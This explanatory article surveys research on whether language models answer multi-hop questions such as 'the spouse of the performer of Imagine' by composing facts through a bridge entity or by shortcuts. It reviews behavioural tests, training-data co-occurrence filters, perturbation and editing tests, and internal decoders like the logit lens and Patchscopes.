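# Composition or shortcut: using internal signals to label individual multi-hop questions

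## What does it mean to answer a multi-hop question by composition or by shortcut?

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on two or more separate facts, linked by something the question doesn't name. Researchers use these questions to test whether language models (programs trained to predict the next piece of a text) can combine the facts they have learned or can only repeat them one at a time. But a model can sometimes answer correctly without combining any facts, so a correct answer alone doesn't show whether it combined them.

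*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the expected completion is Yoko Ono. Reaching that answer by reasoning takes two facts, that John Lennon performed Imagine and that his spouse was Ono. The song is the head entity, which the prompt names. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the prompt does not name, and Ono is the answer entity. The first hop is the step from Imagine to Lennon, and the second is the step from Lennon to Ono. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and each question together with its accepted answers is an item.

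Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use a compact notation for this. A fact is a triplet (e1, r1, e2), here (Imagine, performer, John Lennon), and the relation acts as a function, so that r1(e1) = e2. The other fact gives r2(e2) = e3. Putting one inside the other yields

r2(r1(e1)) = e3

or, in the example, spouse(performer(Imagine)) = Yoko Ono. A function returns a single value, so Yang and colleagues keep to relations with only one correct object, or with one that is better known than the rest. "Spouse" needs the second allowance, since Lennon married twice.

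### Two routes to Yoko Ono

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. A stack of layers then updates those vectors. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes information within a position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. A 32-layer model reading a ten-token prompt therefore produces 320 hidden states, and a trace of John Lennon could appear in any of them. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a prediction of the next token.

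Composition means computing the bridge entity and then using it to reach the answer. Biran and colleagues trace this process at two positions, the last token of the head entity (t1) and the last token of the whole prompt (t2). By the time the model reaches "Imagine", it has already read "the spouse of the performer of", so it has all the information it needs at t1. In the early layers, the hidden state at t1 comes to encode John Lennon. Middle layers carry the information to t2, where the hidden state comes to encode Yoko Ono in later layers. For questions that LLaMA 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, answered correctly, Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity first became readable at t1 around layer 9 on average, and the answer entity at t2 around layer 16. However, they could read the bridge entity at t1 for only 56% of those questions, so it is unclear how the model answered the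 rest.

In the other route, direct association, the model answers from the head entity and the question without computing the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues describe one form this could take, in which the model treats the whole query as a single relation. It would then handle "spouse of the performer of" as one lookup, like "capital of". In the notation above, the model has learned some function h with h(e1) = e3 and never evaluates r1(e1).

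*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found what look like both routes in one small model, Llama 3 3B. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym (bogus, authentic, auténtico), the English antonym showed up clearly in the hidden states before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director (Cape Fear, Martin Scorsese, 1942), it produced correct years with no readable sign of the director. The difference may be partly explained by how the model represents each task. In some tasks, a single shift, the same for every input, leads from the input's vector to the answer's vector. The better such a shift fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate step (r² = 0.65 across tasks). The method could have missed a representation of the director, but that alone would not easily explain the contrast between two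 tasks of the same form.

To answer by composition, a model must compute the bridge entity and then reason from it to the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that fail on two-hop questions when the second hop differs from what they were trained on. Their lower layers represent the bridge entity correctly, but their upper layers have mostly learned to map such representations to outputs rather than reason over them.

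### Latent and written reasoning

Both routes happen before the model writes a word. Reasoning without written intermediate steps is called latent reasoning. In chain of thought, the model writes out its steps ("The performer of Imagine is John Lennon. His spouse was...") and reads its own text as it goes, so the bridge entity appears in the text. A model can also combine latent reasoning with chain of thought. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that, with chains of the same length, a model able to take two hops per written step could reason twice as deep as a model that takes one.

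How well models reason latently depends on the model and the test. *Physics of Language Models* reports training models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each test prompt supplied three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. No model reliably beat guessing, which would score 33.3%. Much stronger models do better on facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, posted in January 2026, includes questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) With no written steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Few texts can connect Tesla with radon in this way, so a correct answer to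 the Tesla question is unlikely to come from a familiar pairing, but that explanation is harder to dismiss for most benchmark questions.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, prefer to evaluate reasoning in its written form. They define reasoning as a search whose length depends on the problem, and they argue that a single pass through a fixed stack of layers cannot carry out such a search in general. But they accept that a transformer can perform a fixed sequence of operations in one pass, and a two-hop question needs only two steps in a known order. Their objection therefore applies much more to latent reasoning of unlimited length than to the Imagine question.

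### What "shortcut" can mean

People use "shortcut" to mean a fact about the training data, an event inside a model, or sometimes any answer that skips the bridge entity. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A shortcut available in the data is a regularity that would let a model answer correctly from only part of the question. It exists whether or not a given model has learned it, and it comes in several forms:

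- In a subject-object shortcut, the head entity alone suggests the answer, because the two often occur together. Texts about Imagine often mention Ono, so a model might complete even the nonsensical "The spouse of Imagine is" with her name. Khandelwal and Pavlick's data contain a neater case. Asked for the capital of the country where Mount Rainier National Park lies, a model should say Washington, D.C., and Mount Rainier happens to stand in the state of Washington.
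- In a relation-object shortcut, the relations suggest the answer with no head entity at all. "The spouse of the performer is" names no song, yet a model may still offer Yoko Ono because she is a famous spouse of a famous performer.
- In a substring shortcut, the answer sits inside the name of the head entity. The Toyota Alphard is a car made by Toyota, whose headquarters are in the Japanese city of Toyota, so a model that copies the first word of the car's name gets the headquarters right.

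To say that a model used a shortcut is to make a claim about one model and one question. Showing that a shortcut was available doesn't establish that the model used it. A model may complete "The spouse of Imagine is" with Ono's name and still reach her name through Lennon when it gets the full prompt. Failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that the model composed either, since the search may have targeted the wrong regularity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses a more behavioural criterion, counting a shortcut when a model answers the multi-hop question correctly but fails one of the single-hop questions. This identifies items where the model apparently lacked a fact it needed for composition, but misses those where it knows both facts and answers without combining them, which is the main concern with a song as famous as Imagine.

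A direct mapping from the whole question to the answer differs from a shortcut because it depends on all the parts of the question. Like composition, it fails if the song or either relation is removed. The film task may be an example. The prompt gave ten solved examples and then a new title, so the model needed both the title and the pattern in the examples to give the right year, and it showed no sign of the director on the way. Removing every item with a subject-object, relation-object or substring shortcut from a benchmark could therefore still leave items that models answer directly. An item label records whether a given model answered a given item by composition or by direct association. Using a shortcut and using a whole-question mapping both count as direct association, because neither computes the bridge entity.

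### Why a correct answer does not settle it

If h(e1) and r2(r1(e1)) are both Yoko Ono, a grader who sees only the answer "Yoko Ono" can't tell whether the model composed or used a shortcut. High accuracy over many questions doesn't show that the model composes either. Khandelwal and Pavlick found many correct answers with no trace of the intermediate step, and across tasks the strength of that trace was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22).

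A correct answer does show whether the model composed the facts when the experimenter controls what the model could have learned. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models trained on invented facts, so that no existing text could have paired the head entity with the answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Such a success is good evidence of latent reasoning. It doesn't show much about how the same model answers a question about the spouse of the performer of Imagine, because the training data already paired Imagine with the answer.

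A model can also use both routes at once. Yang and colleagues think a model probably doesn't use one fixed procedure to make a prediction, but may add up several, from matching word sequences it has seen before to actual multi-hop reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues studied an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, using a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with features for California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin, so the intermediate step affected the answer. They also report that shortcut reasoning coexisted with this two-step reasoning on the same prompt.

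Results on a related task suggest that such mixtures may be common. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines prompts in which the right answer depends on a time reference, such as which sports team someone belonged to. Information about the time can reach the final position directly or through the tokens that name the subject. When the experiment left both routes, one route, or neither open, the routes' contributions were largely additive, and most instances used both. These prompts are not multi-hop questions, so the proportions may not carry over.

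Khandelwal and Pavlick's results seem to separate more cleanly. They scored each example by how high the intermediate value ranked among the words readable from the hidden states, with 1 for first place and lower scores for lower ranks. 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, which is encouraging for two-way labelling. But the score measures how visible the intermediate value is, so an example can score high even when a direct route supplies much of the answer. A labelling method needs a rule for which label to give in such cases.

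### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked models of OpenAI's GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often failed the combined question even when they answered both single-hop questions correctly, and the researchers called the rate of these failures the compositionality gap. On four tasks of their own, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The gap was smaller for models that reason in writing, at 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o. When models answer without written steps, the remainder (100% minus the gap) is called latent composability, the share of items answered correctly among those whose single facts the model knows. Neither measure shows whether the model composed those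 correct answers, although the name "latent composability" implies that it did.

### Why anyone wants a label for a single item

Averages can hide large differences between questions. Yang and colleagues found signs of both hops together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance, so the average evidence for composition seems weak. But the evidence was strong for up to 23% of their question types, where the two-hop pathway appeared in more than 80% of prompts. Questions of the same type can also differ. When the task was to add 100 to a number and double the result, Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples spread across the whole range from no visible intermediate value to a clear one, so a single label for the task would be wrong for many of them.

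The route also matters for model editing. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it names a different performer for "Imagine". The model's answer about the performer's spouse should change too if it composes, but if it goes directly from the song to Ono, it will still answer Ono. Yang and colleagues raise this concern about model editing in general. Engineers could use labels for individual questions to predict which answers an edit might fail to update.

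The broadest reason concerns what a score means, a problem educational testing has dealt with for longer. Response-process evidence is evidence about how test takers arrive at their answers. NAGB's *Evidence based on Response Processes*, slide notes from the board that oversees the main US national school assessment, gives a close parallel: anyone who claims that a test measures higher-level thinking has to show that test takers are not just recalling something from memory. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, trace the formal recognition of such evidence to the 1999 edition of the professional standards for testing, which suggested questioning test takers about their strategies and recording eye movements or response times. Few researchers took up the suggestion. Padilla and Benítez cite a 2007 review in which only 1.8% of validity papers looked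 at response processes.

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, American Psychological Association and National Council on Measurement in Education, do not call for response-process evidence in every case. If several methods solve a problem and the tester cares only whether the test taker solved it, the method does not matter. Someone who wants a model to get facts right can take the same view of the Imagine question. But researchers usually read a multi-hop score as a measure of combining facts. That is a claim about process, and the *Standards* call for theoretical or empirical evidence to support such claims. They call separately for evidence when a tester wants to interpret performance on specific items.

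## What can be learned about an item without looking inside the model?

The easiest evidence to get about how a model answered a question comes from its other answers. An experimenter can delete part of the prompt, ask for the two facts separately, search the training text for a familiar pairing, or change a fact and see whether the answer changes with it. None of this requires access to hidden states, so it works on closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as open ones. Using an internal signal is worth the extra work only if it works better than these tests.

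### Deleting part of the question

An ablated prompt is a question with a piece missing. Biran and colleagues used two kinds to filter a set of 82,020 two-hop prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Dropping the head entity gives "The spouse of the performer is", which is meant to detect relation-object shortcuts. Dropping the first relation gives "The spouse of Imagine is", which is meant to detect subject-object shortcuts. The researchers ran both prompts on six models and discarded an item for a given model if either prompt produced the correct answer. This removed between 10% of the items (for Pythia 12B) and 14% (for LLaMA 3 70B).

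The result applies to one model and one item, as a label should, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Ono's name. Because a song can't have a spouse, a sensible reader would guess that the prompt means the spouse of the song's performer. A model that reads the prompt the same way computes John Lennon before reaching Ono. The filter discards the item even though the model composed its answer to the ablated prompt.

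It is also unclear what the model's failure on both prompts shows. Biran and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token, so an item survives the test even if "Ono" was a close second. An association too weak to produce the answer on an ablated prompt might still produce it on the full one. An item also survives if the model maps the whole question directly to the answer, because that mapping needs every part of the question. The many correctly answered questions for which the researchers could find no readable bridge entity had all survived this test.

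### Asking for each fact separately

A model can't compose facts it doesn't have, so many researchers require it to answer "Who performed Imagine?" and "Who was John Lennon's spouse?" before they count its answer to the full question.

*Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020) tested whether systems that looked for answers in supplied documents could also answer the sub-questions. One system could find the answer "1999" by matching the nearby words "Guns N Roses", yet fail the sub-question it should have solved first. *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (2022) found similar behaviour in a model that answered without supplied documents. The model got 85% of multi-hop questions right when it could answer both single-hop questions, and still got 46% right when it could answer only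 the second.

Newer models also answer multi-hop questions correctly while missing at least one sub-question, though estimates vary. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), Llama 2 did this on about 10% of questions, compared with close to 50% for older models fine-tuned on the task. *MoreHopQA* (2024) reports 28.7% for GPT-4 and 19.3% for Llama 3 70B, both with written reasoning, and classifies all such cases as shortcut reasoning.

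That classification is too confident. A grader may reject a correct sub-answer because of its form, or the model may fail on one wording of a question it would answer correctly in another. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable such checks are on questions about dates and the order of events, by asking for each fact in several paraphrases and requiring a correct answer every time. This removed 15–44% of the items that had passed the usual check, in which the model answers each sub-question once. A single right answer can therefore come from unstable knowledge, and presumably a single wrong answer can too.

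The requirement also does little to rule out the most obvious shortcuts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses 20 chains, one of which runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and keeps a chain if the model answers both single-hop questions and the combined one. A model that knows that the Eiffel Tower is in France and that the capital of France is Paris could still answer the combined question from the much more familiar pairing of the tower with Paris, and the chain would be kept.

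Results on these chains also depended on the wording of the combined question. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, solved 12 of the 20 with one phrasing and 14 with another. Wrong answers may be more informative than right ones, because the models often gave the bridge entity itself, such as "Denmark" for a question about the capital of Hamlet's country. Such an answer is decent behavioural evidence that the model completed the first hop, but this evidence is available only when the model fails.

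### Searching the training text

Neither test controls for what was in the model's training data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Biran's filter in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. If related facts appeared together in the training text, a correct answer might come from composition or from memorising those facts together.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for such pairings directly. They took 3,000 questions of two to four hops from MQuAKE, a benchmark for testing edits to a model's knowledge, and counted the Wikipedia paragraphs that contained both the head entity and the answer. More than two thirds of the questions had at least one such paragraph, and some had over 10,000. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together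 35,435 times, so a model hardly needs to identify Twitter's chief executive to guess that person's citizenship. The footballer Nick Rimando and London never appeared together. (The question there was about the capital of the country where Rimando's sport originated.)

String matching makes these counts rough. Ju and colleagues report 25,834 Wikipedia paragraphs linking Fanta with Atlanta, where its manufacturer is based. That seems far too many for a soft drink, and the search may have matched "Fanta" inside words like "Fantasy". Matching can also miss real pairings, for example when a page calls Yoko Ono only "Ono" or "Lennon's widow".

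Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually search a proxy corpus, a large collection of text that probably resembles it. Ju and colleagues repeated their count on a sample of Dolma, an open training corpus, and the co-occurrence rates correlated at 0.74 with those from Wikipedia. That correlation is high enough to estimate how common shortcuts are in a benchmark, but the result for a single item could easily be wrong, especially when the proxy contains no matches and the real training data might contain a few.

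### SOCRATES

The most thorough attempt to remove shortcuts from a test is SOCRATES, a dataset of 7,232 items across 17 relation types. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem of shortcuts with a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The head entity is Johansson, the bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many texts mention both her and the country, so a model could answer correctly while ignoring the Olympics.

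To build SOCRATES, the researchers excluded items whose head and answer entities appeared together in a proxy corpus of 4.8 billion documents. They also removed items that a model might guess or answer from a partial match between names. They then checked Compositional Celebrities, the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used for early estimates of the compositionality gap. The head and answer entities co-occurred in 85.3% of those items, so most of them would fail the SOCRATES filter.

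The researchers then tested 41 models, scoring each by latent composability, a measure that doesn't penalize a model for facts it doesn't know. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 7.6% when it had to answer immediately and 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning, so it could use the facts in the questions but rarely combined them without writing out its reasoning. Scores were about three times as high on a version of the test that was more open to shortcuts.

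The overall 7.6% combines very different results, since GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. The overall figure is so close to the figure for years that year questions must dominate it. If it pools all items equally, country questions can make up at most 9% of those GPT-4o was scored on, because 84.5% accuracy on that 9% would produce 7.6% overall even if every other answer were wrong. A test with more country questions would have made the same model look far better at latent reasoning, so anyone reporting a corrected score has to state how they weighted the relation types.

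Current models do better, although the tests differ. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning switched off, on two-hop questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" From memory, the models correctly answered 37–64% of the questions for which they knew both facts. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the models answered every two-hop question correctly.

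Detkov and colleagues say their filter removes chains that a model could answer without composing, but it is looser than the SOCRATES filter. It removes a chain if Wikidata, a public database of facts, directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, or if one entity appears in the name of an earlier one. The researchers did not search running text. Wikidata is unlikely to link Jaws directly with the year 1946, but an ordinary page about Steven Spielberg could easily mention both. Some of the improvement since 2024 surely reflects better models, but it is hard to say how much reflects the filter or the choice of relations.

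### From a filtered benchmark to a single item

SOCRATES gives a more trustworthy average than an unfiltered benchmark, but its filter does not reliably label individual items, whether it removes or keeps them.

For a removed item, co-occurrence shows only that the training text offered a shortcut. Searching one proxy corpus gives the same result for all 41 models, although a large model might compose an answer that a small one could only have memorised. Ju and colleagues did find a slight connection between co-occurrence and a model's internal activity. In GPT-J, an older open model, the neurons most important for a multi-hop question overlapped a little less with those for its single-hop questions when the head and answer entities often appeared together. This small average difference can't show which individual questions the model answered by composition.

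Using co-occurrence as a label could miss most of the items a model composes. Suppose every co-occurring item in Compositional Celebrities is labelled direct and the remaining 14.7% are labelled composed. If the items a model composes co-occur as often as the others, the label would find only 14.7% of the composed items (its sensitivity). It would also correctly label 85.3% of the direct answers, but so would labelling a random 85.3% of all items direct. The label probably performs better than this, since shortcuts should be more common where the text offers them. How much better depends on how often models compose despite having a shortcut available, which nobody has measured.

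The threefold difference in scores doesn't measure that quantity. Models may have used shortcuts on many of the items that the filter removed. But entities that often appear together also tend to be famous, and a model may compute a famous bridge entity more easily. The filter removes the Imagine question, which is easy as well as compromised. Part of the difference could also come from the mix of relation types, unless that mix is the same in both versions of the test.

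A model may still use a shortcut on an item that the filter kept. The proxy corpus may lack a page that the developer used. The text may also link the two entities in a way that a search for their names would miss. For example, a page about people born in the year of the Los Angeles Olympics could connect Scarlett Johansson to the right answer without containing the words "United States". A model can also sometimes guess. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so always naming it would be a decent strategy on questions of this type. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* limits this risk by using templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%.

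Training a model on invented facts, as in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, gives much more control over what it has read. But models combine these facts less readily than facts learned in ordinary training. Karmim and colleagues found that small models trained on invented biographies answered two-hop questions only about people who had appeared in two-hop statements during training. So these experiments can't simply replace a test on real facts.

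### Changing the question

A perturbation test changes the question and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. This gives more direct evidence of how the model reaches its answer than a search of the training text, because it tests how the model responds.

Arithmetic suits the method well. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages. They tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that had been trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each model and language, they kept only the problems that the model could solve within ten attempts without writing any reasoning. These cases are ambiguous because the model might have computed the answer silently or remembered it from a leaked copy of the benchmark.

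They then edited each problem in two ways. In one edit they changed a single number so that the old answer should no longer be correct. A model that had memorised the problem might still give the old answer. In the other they reworded and reordered the problem without changing its meaning, which should trouble a model that had memorised the wording but not one that computes the answer. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model show both effects:

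| Language | Old answer after number change, no written reasoning | Old answer after number change, written reasoning | Correct after paraphrase, no written reasoning | Correct after paraphrase, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% | 98% |
| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |
| Telugu | 33% | 18% | 76% | 78% |

Without written reasoning, the three models gave the old answer at rates from 27% to 52% across the 11 languages. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some problems but mostly recomputed their answers. They treat the rates as an upper bound on memorisation, because about 10% of the edited problems still had the same answer.

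The bound may be quite loose. With written reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old English answer 20% of the time, and it probably didn't recall all of those answers after working through the new numbers. If that 20% mostly reflects failed edits and chance matches over ten attempts, the extra 12 percentage points without written reasoning are a better estimate of recall. But the number test checks only whether the model repeats the old answer, so it doesn't distinguish wrong new answers from correct ones, and the remaining 68% can't all count as successful reasoning.

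This is awkward to apply to the Imagine question. Paraphrasing it ("Who was married to the singer of Imagine?") doesn't help much, because Yoko Ono remains the answer and a strong association between Ono and the song would survive almost any rewording. Changing the song creates a different item, with its own bridge entity and possible shortcut. The experimenter would like to change who performed Imagine while leaving the question alone.

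One way to test whether a model relies on memory is to give it documents in which the facts are different. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) kept the questions from an existing benchmark but replaced the intermediate and final answers in the accompanying passages with fictional ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 59.08% exact matches to 50.86%, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 34.96% to 24.77%. Adding passages that supported plausible wrong chains lowered the scores further, to 47.74% and 19.30%. The initial drop suggests that memory had helped with some of the original questions, though a language model rewrote the passages and may have introduced errors.

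Even where memory did help, the test doesn't show how the model used it. Yun and colleagues describe a model that, without seeing any documents, correctly names Mike Medavoy as a founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. They treat this as reliance on memory rather than reasoning over the passages, which is fair for a test of reading. But the model could have recalled the company, Orion Pictures, and then its founder, which would be the composition from memory that a latent two-hop test is meant to measure.

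Another way to test an item is to edit a fact stored in the model. Ju and colleagues describe a model that has Japan stored as the next Olympic host and answers "Asia" when asked for the host's continent. After an edit that makes France the host, it should answer "Europe". If it still answers "Asia", it may have linked the Olympics to Asia directly. The team edited GPT-J and LLaMA 2 7B and attributed about 20% of the failures to shortcuts. In those cases, the head and answer entities also tended to appear together more often in the training text.

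However, an update can also fail for another reason. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) separates questions in which the edited fact supplies the final answer from those in which it supplies the bridge entity. After ordinary fine-tuning, one Qwen model answered 81–89% of questions correctly when the new entity was the final answer. When the new entity was the bridge, each of the three models in the study answered only about 30% correctly, even though they had already learned the second fact. Fine-tuning had trained them to output the new entity but had not produced a representation of it that the second hop could use. So if an engineer changes the performer of Imagine and the model still answers Yoko Ono, the model may have been using a shortcut, or the edit may have stored the new performer where the second hop can't use it.

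## How is the bridge entity detected inside the model?

In behavioural tests, researchers use a model's answers to infer whether John Lennon played any part in producing the answer Yoko Ono. They can also look for Lennon in the model's hidden states with a decoder, a method that turns a hidden state into words. Much of the evidence on two-hop questions comes from two decoders, the logit lens and Patchscopes. Both find the bridge entity often enough to support claims about averages, but neither is reliable on a single question.

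### Reading one token with the logit lens

To predict the next token, a transformer rescales its last hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there.

Yang and colleagues use the lens to measure how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the measurement has three steps:

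1. Run the prompt through the model and record the hidden state x after layer l, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. The phrase is "the performer of Imagine", so this is the last token of "Imagine".
2. Apply the logit lens to x to get a probability for every token.
3. Look up the probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name, here "John", and take its logarithm.

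The result is the entity recall score. With W as the output matrix and LayerNorm as the rescaling,

EntRec(l) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) W)["John"]

A probability of 1% gives a score of −4.6 and 0.01% gives −9.2, so a score closer to zero means stronger recall.

A single score is hard to interpret because "John" is a common token that might get some probability after almost any phrase about a person. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the original prompt with an altered one. In an entity substitution, they replace the song, which would give something like "The spouse of the performer of Thriller is". In a relation substitution, they keep the song and change the relation, as in "The spouse of a plagiarist of Imagine is". If "John" scores higher in the original prompt than in the altered one, recall has risen. This should happen about half the time for a model that doesn't connect the description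 with Lennon.

The score uses only the first token of the name, so it can't distinguish John Lennon from John Legend, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it an approximation. As a check, they shifted LLaMA 2 7B's hidden state in the direction that increases the score and looked at what the model would write after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'," with a comma at the end. In most middle and late layers, the shift raised the probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name more often than chance. This supports the score as a measure of something the model can use, but it doesn't show how high the score has to be before the model has identified the singer.

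The lens also works poorly in early layers. It assumes that hidden states represent a word the same way in every layer, which is roughly true near the end of the model and less so earlier. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tried the lens on a prompt with Mars as the bridge entity and "red" as the answer. Both words appeared in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth the lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The lens works earlier in some models than in others. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, it gave the bridge entity a high probability by layer 5, before the answer began to appear.

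### What a rise in recall shows about one question

Yang and colleagues ran the comparison on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as those asking for the spouse of a song's singer. In LLaMA 2 7B, entity substitution led to a rise for 71% of prompts at the best layer. Chance would give 50%, and the difference is too large to be luck with so many prompts.

But the best layer was layer 31, the last of the model's 32 (numbered from 0). The score there is the model's prediction for the next token after the description. No later layer can carry information from that position to the end of the prompt, so a name that first appeared there could not have helped with the answer. The model may have represented the name earlier in a form that the lens detects less well. Relation substitution peaked at layer 20, which leaves more layers for a second hop, but the score rose less often, in 63% of cases.

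A short calculation shows what these averages imply for one item. Suppose the model resolves the first hop (works out the bridge entity) for a share p of the items. Suppose also, generously, that recall always rises for those items and rises half the time for the others. Then

p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.71

and p = 0.42. Out of 100 items, recall rises for 71, made up of 42 that the model resolved and 29 that rose by luck. A rise therefore makes it 59% likely (42/71) that the model resolved the first hop, compared with 42% before anyone looked. The same calculation for the other results gives:

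| LLaMA 2 model | Substitution | Recall rises | Implied share resolved | Chance that an item with a rise is resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Entity | 71% | 42% | 59% |
| 7B | Relation | 63% | 26% | 41% |
| 13B | Entity | 72% | 44% | 61% |
| 13B | Relation | 64% | 28% | 44% |
| 70B | Entity | 78% | 56% | 72% |
| 70B | Relation | 76% | 52% | 68% |

The 7B model can't have resolved both 42% and 26% of the same items, so the assumptions must be wrong for at least one kind of substitution, and are probably wrong for both. Replacing Imagine with another song can lower the score for "John" just because Imagine and Lennon are closely associated, whatever the prompt asks about the song. Keeping the song and asking about its plagiarist leaves that association in place, so the score may stay high even when the model resolved "the performer of Imagine" in the original.

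Some types of question have much better results than the average. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, entity substitution raised recall in the 7B model 97% of the time. Under the same assumptions, though, the model resolves 94% of those items overall, and observing a rise increases the probability for a given item only to 97%. The rate at which recall rose is also probably a little too high, because it is the best result from 32 layers and the type has just 38 prompts. Of all 52 types, 18 exceeded 80% in the 7B model and 34 did in the 70B model. Some of that increase may come from better factual recall, because the researchers didn't limit the test to songs, novels and companies that each model could identify.

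Using more substitutes would make the test stronger. Yang and colleagues picked one at random for each item, which is enough to estimate an average. If an experimenter compared Imagine with 20 other songs, an unresolved item would beat all 20 only about once in 21 times. On the same assumptions, and starting from 42%, beating all 20 would make resolution about 94% likely. The model might still have only associated the song with Lennon, without working out who performed it.

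### Reading a whole name with Patchscopes

Biran and colleagues use Patchscopes, in which the model itself generates a text description of a hidden state. The method uses two prompts. The source prompt is the question, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The target prompt is a list of names with short descriptions. It begins "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", continues with similar entries for Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with a bare "x".

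The experimenter runs the source prompt and copies the hidden state at "Imagine" after one layer, called the source layer. The experimenter then runs the target prompt and, at some target layer, replaces the hidden state at "x" with the copy. The model then writes the next entry in the list. If that entry is something like "John Lennon: John Lennon is an English singer", Patchscopes has found the bridge entity.

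Patchscopes can produce a full name, so it can distinguish Lennon from Legend. It can also read earlier layers. In LLaMA 2 13B, most successes came from either early or late source layers. The late layers worked almost only when the researchers inserted the state after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. So the early states contained enough information for the model to name the bridge entity, even though the name was not among the lens's top tokens.

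The main weakness is the number of attempts per item. Biran and colleagues inserted the state from every source layer into every target layer and sampled three continuations each time. They counted the bridge entity as encoded at a source layer if any continuation from that layer was about it. For a 32-layer model, that makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 attempts per item. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming Lennon by accident, and the attempts were independent, 26% of items would produce at least one false success. For an 80-layer model, with 19,200 attempts, the figure would be 85%. The real accident rate is unknown and the attempts are certainly not independent, but larger models do involve more attempts. The published decoding rates have no baseline for accidental matches. A simple control would be to search the same continuations for a plausible wrong name, such as Paul McCartney.

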